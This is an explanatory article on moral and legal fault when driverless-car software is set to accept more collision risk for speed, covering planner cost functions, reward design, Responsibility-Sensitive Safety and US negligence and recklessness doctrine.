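# Fault and liability when a self-driving car is programmed to accept more risk for speed or traffic flow

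## Why every self-driving car trades some safety for speed

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving within set conditions, such as one city or fair weather, without anyone having to watch the road. Most people encounter these systems in driverless taxis. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

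Every self-driving car has to balance arriving sooner against the risk of hurting someone. Human drivers make this tradeoff as they drive, often without noticing, but for a driverless fleet, engineers make it in advance and managers approve it. If their choice leads to a crash, who is morally and legally at fault?

Much depends on the level of automation in use. Engineers and regulators use a scale of six levels, 0 to 5, from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard of the engineering association SAE International. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system can handle both at once, but the driver must stay fully engaged with either. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), under which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes, classes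 these two levels as driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system asks. At Level 4, which is how Waymo classifies its taxis, nobody needs to be ready as long as the car stays within its set conditions. A Level 5 system would have no such conditions.

A car's automation level depends on which feature is running, so it can change during a trip. It also depends on the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver and is neglecting that role. After a crash with driver assistance on, the driver is therefore the obvious person to blame, at least at first. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no driving role to neglect, so attention turns to the company.

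### Risk, and why it never falls to zero

Risk here means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, summed over the possible harms. The sum includes both a small chance of a death and a larger chance of a dented door. A risk trade is a design choice that accepts a higher chance or severity of a crash in return for less delay or smoother traffic.

Any car that moves among people has to trade some safety for speed, because only a car kept off the road poses no risk to traffic. Suppose a car needs half a second to react and then brakes hard. To be sure of stopping for a child who steps out one metre ahead, it would have to pass every parked car at about 3.6 mph. That is walking pace, at which a mile takes more than 15 minutes. Stopping in a live lane is also dangerous, since the car risks being hit from behind and other drivers have to steer around it.

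Better sensors reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. No sensor can show for certain what another driver is about to do, and most can't detect what is behind a van, so designers still have to decide how the car should drive past one.

Public discussion has often focused on a more dramatic choice, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car must hit one person or another. This scenario comes from the trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram from five people onto one. In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote in early 2015 that journalists, regulators and academics had asked "who to kill" more than any other question over the previous year. Smith had proposed a version of the thought experiment in 2012 but now thought such dilemmas were overhyped.

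Smith's reasons are practical. Once automated cars can reliably replace human drivers, they should very rarely have to choose among victims, because a car that drives carefully will mostly avoid such situations or can brake early enough to make them less severe. The car would also lack information that is given in the dilemma, such as how many people are in the next vehicle and how badly a given manoeuvre would hurt them. For emergencies, Smith suggested weighting a few general rules (slow down, avoid people, avoid obstacles, stay in the lane) and accepting that these will sometimes fail.

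Smith saw "How safe is safe enough?" as the fundamental question in deciding when to bring automated cars to market while human drivers continue to kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States. The same question applies on every street after the launch. "Drive carefully enough" is good advice, but extra care takes time, and somebody has to decide how much care is enough.

The dilemmas are useful because they raise questions of principle, such as whether a passenger's safety may count for more than a pedestrian's, that also apply to milder choices about who carries a little more risk. A taxi chooses its speed and following distance all the time, but it may never have to choose between two victims. At 30 mph, a two-second gap is 27 metres and a one-second gap is 13. The shorter gap lets more cars through the junction but leaves less room to stop. Similarly, a car that waits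 for a longer gap before turning across oncoming traffic is less likely to cause a collision but holds up the queue behind it.

Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said the change was necessary for growth in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the cars' common-sense decisions involve trade-offs. For example, when a delivery truck blocks the lane, the rules forbid both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round the truck, as most people would.

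An assertive manoeuvre does not always trade safety for speed, though. David Margines, another Waymo product director, claimed that the more human style had made the cars safer as well as quicker, partly because an assertive driver is more predictable to others. That is plausible, but *It's Not Your Imagination* (SFist, 2025) reported the claim while noting that SFist had not seen the data. If the faster option really is the safer one, choosing it involves no loss of safety that would need defending.

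A fleet can have a good overall safety record and still make particular choices that add too much risk to save a few seconds. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers have, according to Bindley, but that figure doesn't show whether each choice was reasonable.

### Parked cars at 30 mph

In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi is travelling along a street with a 30 mph limit and cars parked at the kerb. Its planner, the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, has estimated the risk that a pedestrian is hidden between the parked cars. The planner uses a formula called a cost function to compare driving at 30 mph with slowing to 25 mph. It accepts the risk and chooses 30 mph, which saves 24 seconds a mile. A child steps out 15 metres ahead. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes, slowing by 7 metres per second every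 second.

A car's stopping distance has two parts. The car travels *v* × *t* at its original speed *v* during the reaction time *t*, then another *v*² / 2*a* while braking at a rate *a*.

| | At 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to drive one mile | 144 s | 120 s |
| Distance before the brakes act | 5.6 m | 6.7 m |
| Braking distance to a standstill | 8.9 m | 12.8 m |
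| Total stopping distance | about 14.5 m | about 19.5 m |
| Speed on reaching the child at 15 m | 0 (stops half a metre short) | about 18 mph |

The last figure is calculated from the distance left for braking. At 30 mph the car travels 6.7 of the 15 metres before it begins to slow, which leaves 8.3 metres. Its speed on impact is the square root of *v*² − 2*a* × 8.3, which is √(180 − 116) = 8 m/s, or about 18 mph.

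Approaching 5 mph faster therefore adds 18 mph to the speed at impact, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and the faster car also travels farther before it starts braking. Under these assumptions, the highest speed from which the taxi could stop in time is about 25.5 mph.

The result depends on the child stepping out 15 metres ahead. If the distance had been more than about 19.5 metres, the taxi would have stopped from either speed. At 10 metres, it would have hit the child at about 18 mph if it had been travelling at 25 mph, and at about 26 mph if it had been travelling at 30 mph. The choice of speed determines whether there is a collision only when the distance is between roughly 14.5 and 19.5 metres. The distance cannot be predicted, so the planner's estimate has to cover all of these cases.

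Along 100 metres of parked cars, driving at 30 mph saves the taxi about a second and a half. Hubbard's figures come to about 51,000 Waymo rides a day in California. If each ride included one mile like this, the faster setting would save about 340 hours of travel daily. The danger grows in the same proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that a child steps out in the critical range once in ten million such miles. The fleet would then hit nearly two children a year whom slower taxis would have missed. The engineers could have worked out that number in advance, though no one could have known which children would be hit.

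A similar real crash happened on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates serious transport accidents. The child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

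Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child at once and braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison measures how well the car reacted once the child came into view. NHTSA's investigators also wanted to know whether the car had used "appropriate caution" before then, since it was near a school during drop-off hours, with children and double-parked vehicles around, according to the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened their inquiry.

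With the same reaction time and braking, and the child appearing at the same distance, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped just short of the child. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes more road (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). The speeds are rounded, and 17 mph was well under the limit at that spot, so this calculation does not prove fault. Neither Waymo nor the two agencies gave a reason for the 17 mph speed in these accounts, so we don't know whether anyone knowingly traded caution for time.

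### Bugs, sensor failures and surprises

The parked-cars example is clearly a knowing trade of safety for speed. Every part of the taxi worked as designed, and the car went ahead when its software had already estimated the danger.

The same taxi could hit the same child for other reasons. A programming error might wipe out the estimate of hidden pedestrians, so that the car speeds up where its designers wanted it to slow down. A camera or laser scanner might fail to detect the child in plain view. Or something might happen that the designers hadn't imagined, such as a child jumping down from the roof of a parked van. Nobody in these cases weighed the danger against saved time and accepted it, though somebody may still have been careless in testing the software or maintaining the sensors.

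Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Driving past a stopped school bus saves time, but it is hard to believe that anyone at Waymo meant the cars to do it, and a software fault seems more likely.

The categories can overlap. Smith pointed out that automatic emergency braking sometimes detects objects that are not there and sometimes misses real ones. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system brakes, which makes the ride smoother but also makes the system miss more real obstacles. A crash after such a miss looks like a sensor failure, but it may result from a threshold that someone set for comfort. A bug also becomes a knowingly accepted risk when a company discovers it but keeps its cars on the road until a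 fix is ready.

### The legal terms

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take in the circumstances. American courts look mainly at how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was, and how burdensome the precautions would have been. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists these factors. For the taxi, the precaution is driving five miles an hour slower, and the burden is an extra 24 seconds a mile.

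Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm however carefully it acted, according to an introductory business course from Lumen Learning. In most US states, an injured person can hold the maker of a defective product strictly liable. A product has a design defect if its intended design, shared by every unit, makes it legally too unsafe. The child's lawyer would consider a design defect claim early, because every taxi in the fleet uses the same planner.

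Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. It can lead to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter. Courts do not award them lightly. For example, a plaintiff seeking them from a medical device maker must usually show that the company knew its product was dangerous, kept selling it and covered up the defect, according to LSU Law's *Punitive Damages*. The best-known case against a carmaker is from 1978, when a California jury awarded punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank.

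## How a driving algorithm accepts risk

The taxi in the parked-cars example drove at 30 mph because its cost function, using numbers that engineers had put in, scored that speed better than 25 mph. Some other driving systems set the trade-off between risk and speed through a cap on the chance of a collision or a rule about following distance. In others, the trade-off results from training or depends on how long the car waits for better sensor data before it acts. Engineers have to implement an instruction such as Waymo's "confidently assertive" through settings like these, and an investigator would find some of them much more easily than others.

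### Putting a price on a collision

The planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest cost. In a stripped-down version, that cost is

*D* × *t* + *C* × *p*

where *t* is the delay in seconds, *p* is the probability of a collision, and *D* and *C* are weights that the engineers choose. Real cost functions have more terms, for example for hard braking or straying from the lane.

Suppose one manoeuvre is faster than another by Δ*t* seconds but adds Δ*p* to the probability of a collision. The faster one comes out cheaper whenever *C* × Δ*p* is less than *D* × Δ*t*, which means whenever

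Δ*p* < (*D* / *C*) × Δ*t*

Suppose a planner assigns a penalty *D* of 1 to each second of delay and a penalty *C* of 1,000,000 to a collision. It will then accept up to 2 in a million of extra collision probability to save 2 seconds. The ratio *D* / *C* is the most extra collision probability it will accept per second saved, here one in a million. Only the ratio matters, so penalties of 10 and 10,000,000 would produce the same driving. Both pairs treat a collision as equivalent to a million seconds of delay, or about eleven and a half days. An engineer who chose 1,000,000 because it looked large may not have considered that equivalence.

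On the street with parked cars, driving at 30 mph saves 24 seconds a mile. With these weights, the planner would choose 30 mph as long as the extra risk stayed below 24 in a million per mile, or one collision in about 42,000 miles. The earlier illustration assumed one extra collision in ten million miles, which is far below that limit, so the planner would choose 30 mph. To make it slow down for a risk that small, the engineers would have to raise the collision weight above 240 million, making one collision count as much as more than seven and a half years of delay.

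An algorithm that gives every collision the same weight counts a scraped bumper the same as an injured child. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to include severity that is quick enough for a moving car. The software's estimates of another road user's position and speed are always uncertain, so it works with a range of possible values. For each possible position, angle and speed that would mean a collision, the method multiplies the probability by a severity, then adds up the results. Severity depends on which parts of the two vehicles meet and, in the demonstration, also on the energy of the impact, which grows with the square of speed.

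To save computing time, Tolksdorf and colleagues replace the rectangle representing each vehicle with overlapping circles that cover slightly more ground. This deliberately overestimates the chance of contact, because an underestimate would be more dangerous. A planner can then minimise the resulting risk or keep it under a cap. The calculation starts from an estimate of where the other road user is, so to account for a child hidden behind a van, somebody first has to decide what probability the software should assign to a child being there.

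Weights are also a weaker guide to a car's behaviour than one might expect. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) used weights of −1.5 for a collision, 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort, but other combinations barely changed its score on a standard set of difficult driving scenarios. Removing terms altogether lowered the score more, and the collision terms mattered more on a test with more interaction between vehicles. This is probably because the safe manoeuvre in most traffic is also reasonably quick, so the exact weights matter only when the choice between manoeuvres is close. Those are the cases that end up in court, and an average score can hide them.

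### Google's worked example

Companies rarely publish their weights, but Google published an example in a patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), which continues a 2012 application. In the example, a self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck that partly blocks its view of a traffic light. The car could move to the left-hand lane to see better, at some risk.

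The patent puts the value of knowing the light's colour at 100. Changing lanes would raise the car's chance of reading the light correctly from 60% to 90%, so the move is worth 30. Against that, the planner adds up the things that might go wrong:

| Possible bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
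| A vehicle in the left-hand lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view of other things | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

The score is 30 − 8 = 22, which is above the threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car were planning to turn right at the light, changing lanes would interfere with the turn and add a penalty of 50. The score would then be 30 − 58 = −28, and the car would stay in its lane.

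In this example, the nuisance of finding another route counts for fifty times as much as the chance of hitting a pedestrian. A pedestrian collision has a severity of 100,000 and a spoiled turn has one of 50, so the planner would accept up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting someone to keep its turn, a tradeoff few people would defend if they saw it written down.

Teller and Lombrozo describe these details as illustrative, and a patent shows what a company wanted to protect, which may be very different from the software its cars run. But the example shows that engineers at Google were describing the trade-off in explicit numbers well before driverless taxis carried the public. Their list of bad events even includes passengers disliking sudden acceleration and people in other cars finding a manoeuvre annoying.

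### A cap on the chance of a collision

Another approach is to forbid any plan whose collision probability exceeds a fixed limit, then choose the best-scoring plan from those that remain. Engineers call the limit a chance constraint. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of hitting any of the obstacles at each time step. (MPPI is a method that tries many random sequences of control commands and favours the better ones.) *U-OBCA* (2026) requires the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from obstacles with at least a chosen probability, so a small chance of coming closer remains.

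An engineer sets the maximum permitted probability that the car's planner will break its safety margin. This limit is above zero because a car that guards against everything a human driver might conceivably do, however unlikely, becomes excessively conservative (*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, 2025).

If the planner weighs risk against time, a larger time saving justifies a larger risk. If risk is instead capped at one in a million, the planner may take a risk of 0.9 in a million to save a tenth of a second, but not a risk of 1.1 in a million even to save an hour. A cap on probability also leaves out severity unless the engineers build it in.

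The cap can look stricter than it is. Suppose it allowed a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child on each mile driven past parked cars, and the taxis used all of it. A fleet that drove 51,000 such miles a day, as in the earlier example, would hit about 19 children a year.

A risk cap also depends on how accurately the planner estimates risk. If the software calculates a risk of one in a million when the true risk is one in 100,000, the car exceeds its limit tenfold without the planner detecting it. *Chance-Constrained MPPI* therefore evaluates calibration, meaning how well the estimated risks match what actually happens.

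### Following distance and the flow of traffic

Some rules contain no probabilities. The simplest is a time gap, such as keeping two seconds behind the car in front. If the fronts of successive cars pass a lamp post two seconds apart, 1,800 cars pass in an hour, compared with 3,600 at one second apart. Halving the gap doubles the lane's theoretical flow without any new road, so short gaps appeal to anyone who wants to relieve congestion. Junctions and merging traffic keep the real flow lower.

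Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a more careful rule of the same type. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They accepted that a car surrounded by traffic can't rule out being hit, so they asked how it could avoid causing an accident, given reasonable assumptions about other road users.

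For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *ρa*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ the speed of the front car. The formula imagines that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as *B*. During its response time *ρ*, the rear car might still be accelerating at a rate of up to *a*, and the first two terms give the distance it covers. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, which gives the third term. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car travels before it stops.

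The car measures the two speeds. The other four quantities are parameters that people set in advance. Physics limits some of them, since a car can't brake harder than its tyres allow. But the rear car can't measure how good the front car's brakes are, so people have to assume a value for *B*. The table below shows the effect of *B* when both cars are travelling at 30 mph, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 and *b* = 7 metres per second squared, and cars 4.5 metres long.

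| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Minimum gap | Theoretical flow per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 10.5 m | 3,200 cars an hour |
| 10 m/s² | 12.8 m | 2,800 cars an hour |
| No limit (it could stop dead) | 21.8 m | 1,800 cars an hour |

Whoever assumes that the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², instead of 10, gains about 400 cars an hour but accepts that the rear car may hit a front car that brakes at 9. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that the parameters control a tradeoff between soundness, meaning how rarely reality breaks the assumptions, and usefulness, meaning driving that doesn't hold up traffic. If a car had to assume that the vehicles ahead could brake without limit, it would have to treat each one as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They argued that regulators should set the values, because the values define what each driver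 may assume about the others.

The parameters also determine blame within the model. A car that keeps its distance and brakes as the rule requires bears no responsibility for a crash, even if the crash happened because *B* was too low. A company that chooses *B* itself is partly writing the standard by which it will judge its own cars.

An automated car can react faster than a human driver, so it needs a shorter gap. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, closer to a human driver's, the gap in the middle row would be about 33 metres instead of 13. A company can use the quicker reaction to follow more closely at no extra risk, or keep the longer gap and be safer than a person. Comfort, like traffic flow, favours less cautious driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, notes that the braking RSS demands can be harsh on passengers and waste fuel.

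### Driving learned from rewards

In reinforcement learning, software learns to drive in a simulator instead of following driving rules that someone wrote. It receives rewards for things like progress and penalties for things like collisions, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers call the resulting behaviour a policy. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so it also contains an exchange rate between progress and collisions, though designers don't always work out what that rate is.

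In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 research papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in depth, often writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could calculate how the reward function scored three outcomes: the car arrives, it crashes halfway, or it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked, though presumably everyone would rather the car stayed parked than set off towards a certain crash.

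The next test was to find how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Knox and colleagues called this the indifference point. It is the probability *p* of arriving safely at which

score(parked) = *p* × score(arrive) + (1 − *p*) × score(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives a car 0 for staying parked, 10 for arriving and −90 for crashing. Driving and parking then have the same expected score when nine trips in ten succeed, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. If each trip is one kilometre long, that is one crash every 9.5 kilometres, counting half a kilometre for the trip that ends in the crash. Driving would score higher than parking for any car that crashed less often than that.

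Knox and colleagues compared the results with crash rates for American drivers, including a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have scored a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers above a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues said should not be judged by real-world standards. The others also came from research projects, so the findings don't show how any company trained cars for public roads. A lenient reward function also doesn't prove that the car trained with it crashed that often.

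Researchers had a practical reason to set low penalties for crashes. Untrained software crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too high, it may learn that the best policy is to never move. Knox and colleagues replied that designers could choose the right penalty first, train with a smaller one and raise it as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their process had instead adjusted the reward function by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove. The tolerance for crashes was a by-product of those adjustments, and the teams may never have seen it expressed as a number.

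Three years later, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same problems. Designers still set collision penalties by hand, and the simplest penalties were the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some reward functions penalised every moment of delay, so a car stuck behind an obstacle could earn a higher reward by crashing into it than by waiting. The review adds that the objective functions of conventional planners have these weaknesses too.

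Newer reward functions can still fail the parking test. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked earns nothing and the smaller rewards for speed and progress are left out, driving scores better than parking even if almost five trips in eight end with the car hitting a pedestrian. As the title suggests, the method also controls risk in other ways, so this figure is only weak evidence of how the finished system drives.

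Other designs from 2026 combine the same elements differently. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives a score of −5 to any 3.2-second stretch with a collision or a clear departure from the road. On other stretches, the car earns points for progress, but fewer if it drives uncomfortably or comes close to a collision. Some near misses bring further penalties. To prevent overly cautious driving, *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) includes a reward for getting close to the goal.

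It can be hard to work out how much collision risk a driving algorithm accepts to save time, even when every coefficient in its reward function is known. In the fuller of two reward functions in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the coefficient for a collision is 3 and the coefficient for each time step is 0.000025, so one collision counts as much as 120,000 time steps of delay. But a separate term for velocity has a coefficient a hundred times larger than the one for time, and there are other terms for comfort and lane position. The actual trade-off depends on how all these terms interact on a particular street.

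Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, made the collision penalty adjustable. They trained a policy by having many copies of it drive together on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope eventually to use it in a real vehicle. Each simulated driver received a random collision coefficient between 0 and 1, which the software could read as an input. They did this to fill the streets with varied drivers, some of which avoided collisions at all costs while others largely ignored them.

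The penalty for hitting another vehicle was the coefficient multiplied by (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second). At 30 mph and a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty was about 0.23 points, slightly less than the 0.25 that a driver earned for reaching the next waypoint, typically about five seconds away. Drivers with coefficients below 0.1 were involved in 49% of the collisions, although they should have made up only about a tenth of the traffic. The same trained network could therefore drive carefully or recklessly depending on this one input. Sisask and colleagues set the coefficient to its maximum for their tests.

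The system made some trade-offs that nobody had set. The simulator penalised drivers for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only their own lane, so some learned to drive round it in the oncoming lane. There was also no reward for giving way at crosswalks, which has much the same effect as giving pedestrians' priority a weight of zero. When a pedestrian was waiting to cross, the trained policy stopped in only 39% of the test scenarios, and when one was already crossing, it drove past in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues concluded that the policy was not ready for real roads.

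A car can also learn by imitating recordings of human drivers, in which case the designers may not assign a penalty to collisions. If the recorded drivers passed parked cars at 30 mph, the car will tend to do the same. Its tolerance for risk comes from the tradeoffs that thousands of individual drivers made. The company still decides whose driving to copy and which recordings to leave out, and it can test the result before putting it on the road.

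Researchers have proposed ways to make the choice explicit. Knox and colleagues suggested stating every outcome in money, with deaths priced at the value of a statistical life, which governments use to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against costs. The US Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million in 2020. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, but warns that the measure can mislead if the preferences they state don't reflect their real beliefs. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from the designers' stated objectives and narrows down the weights by asking which of two outcomes they prefer. These methods would leave a record of what the designers were willing to accept. Some planners also build in ethical principles about how to share risk among people.

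### Acting before the sensors agree

Before any planner can weigh risks, the car has to work out what is around it, which takes time. The trade-off here is between accuracy and how quickly the car decides, which is separate from how fast it drives. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes the car as a network of cameras, lasers, radar and other sensors, each with a slightly different view. One camera may detect a pedestrian before another does. Reconciling the two views gives a more accurate picture, but the car keeps moving in the meantime, so engineers must decide how much certainty is enough.

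How long a self-driving car should take to be certain of what it sees depends on where it is. On an empty country road, it can take longer to check whether something far ahead is a pedestrian. On a busy city street, waiting another half second to be certain about a jaywalker could be catastrophic. Cooper and Levy compare this tradeoff between speed and certainty to "a movable dial" whose setting depends on context.

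In the parked-cars example, the taxi driving at 25 mph stopped half a metre short of the child. If the software had spent another tenth of a second confirming what it had seen, the taxi would have travelled a further 1.1 metres before braking and hit the child at about 7 mph. But acting on the first hint is also risky, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may get hit from behind.

Braking quickly and waiting longer to brake can both cause crashes, and waiting is sometimes safer. Developers trade safety for convenience when they add the wait to make the ride smoother or avoid needless stops. Critics said Uber did this with the one-second delay before hard braking in its test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

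Cooper and Levy want cars to record enough data for investigators to distinguish the effects of such a setting from software bugs and broken hardware. For the taxi, useful records would include when each sensor first registered the child, when the software treated the detection as certain enough to act on, and what threshold the engineers had set.

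## What it means to accept a risk knowingly

A car's records can help explain a crash, but how serious the fault is also depends on what people at the company knew. Overlooking a danger is usually less blameworthy than seeing it and going ahead, even if the injuries are the same.

### Four states of mind

The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. It distinguishes four states of mind. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* describes this scheme as dominant in American criminal law. The table applies the scheme to a harmful result, such as an injury.

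| State of mind | Definition | What it would mean for the taxi company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person consciously aims to cause the harm | Managers want the taxis to hit children |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | Managers know that a taxi is about to hit the child behind a particular van |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Managers know that 30 mph is seriously dangerous on this street, have no good reason for it and keep it |
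| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | Nobody checks what happens when a child steps out |

Recklessness and negligence under the Code both require a gross deviation from proper conduct, so criminal negligence is worse than the ordinary carelessness that makes someone liable for damages.

In civil cases, American courts often turn to the Restatement of Torts, which the same institute publishes. Its third edition counts both purpose and knowledge as intent. A person intends a result if they act with the purpose of producing it or know that it is substantially certain to follow, as Kenneth Simons (2006) explains in *Intentional Torts*.

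A person is reckless under the Restatement if they know of a risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in their position, and fail to take a precaution against it. The burden of the precaution must be so small, compared with the danger, that the failure shows indifference. Courts have struggled to apply recklessness consistently. Rapp, in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, calls it one of the oldest concepts in Anglo-American tort law and one of the most poorly understood.

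The company's designers chose 30 mph to save 24 seconds a mile, and the setting would have fully achieved that even if every child had stayed on the pavement. Hurting a child was therefore not their purpose. It is harder to rule out that they knew people would be hurt, because some injuries become predictable when a fleet is large enough.

Recklessness and negligence are the more likely charges, but knowing about a risk is not in itself a fault. Surgeons, for example, know that a few of their patients will die under anaesthetic. A company that measured the danger of driving at 30 mph, weighed it against the benefit and made a sensible decision would be neither reckless nor negligent. Someone who knowingly accepts a risk has the awareness that recklessness requires, but the child's lawyers would still have to prove that the risk was unjustified.

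### What the designers knew and what the planner calculated

Before the crash, the designers may know roughly how often taxis with this setting will hit someone, but not where, when or whom.

During a drive, the planner estimates the risk on a particular street at a particular moment. It might put the chance of hitting a child at one in 10 million beside a row of parked cars at midnight, and at one in 3,000 beside a van outside a school at three in the afternoon. But nobody sees these estimates until they read the log, perhaps months later.

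With the illustrative numbers in Google's patent example, a car could accept up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to keep its planned turn. Anyone who approved such numbers for real cars would have agreed in advance to every case below that limit, including the one outside the school. Similarly, an employer who tells a driver to keep going unless the danger exceeds 1 in 2,000 has accepted the risk, even without knowing when the driver takes it. A defence lawyer could argue that the people at the company knew only averages and that only a machine had estimated the risk on that street, but this argument is weak if the planner was following its designers' instructions.

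With learned driving, the designers may not have agreed to anything so specific. Sisask and colleagues did not program their policy to drive past waiting pedestrians, and they had no figure for how often it did so until they tested it. They did know that the simulator gave no reward for yielding at crosswalks. If a company trained a policy the same way, a court might ask whether that made the result obvious. A company that has seen such a test result can no longer plead ignorance, and if it puts the policy on the road anyway, it is in much the same position as one that wrote the behaviour into a rule.

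### Two injured children a year

Suppose a taxi has a one in 10 million chance of hitting a child each time it drives a mile of parked cars at 30 mph. The fleet does this 20 million times a year, slightly more than in the earlier example. The expected number of children hit each year is

20,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 2

The probability of a year without any such crash is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^20,000,000, which is about *e*⁻², or 14%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 86%. It rises to 98% over two years and 99.8% over three.

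A company with these figures can be practically certain that it will injure a child if it keeps the setting for three years. Read literally, the definitions in the Code and the Restatement seem to make that injury knowing or even intentional.

The American Law Institute anticipated this problem. In an official comment on the Third Restatement's definition of intent, it advises courts to apply the substantial-certainty test only when the defendant knows that the harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group of people within a local area. The taxi company has no such knowledge. If 100,000 children live in the city and share the danger equally, the chance that a taxi will hit any given child is 1 in 50,000 a year.

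Without this limit, many ordinary businesses would commit intentional torts. A parcel company with thousands of vans can be just as sure that one of them will eventually injure someone, even if all its drivers take proper care. The taxi company can also be sure of this if it slows its cars to 25 mph, because they would still hit a child who stepped out 10 metres ahead.

In a later article, *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Simons argued that knowing an activity will statistically cause harm is usually much less culpable than knowing that an act will harm a specific person, and may involve no fault at all. Harm is often nearly certain because the activity involves many acts, or many people who each face a small risk. If each act is justified, doing more of them should not turn them into a serious wrong.

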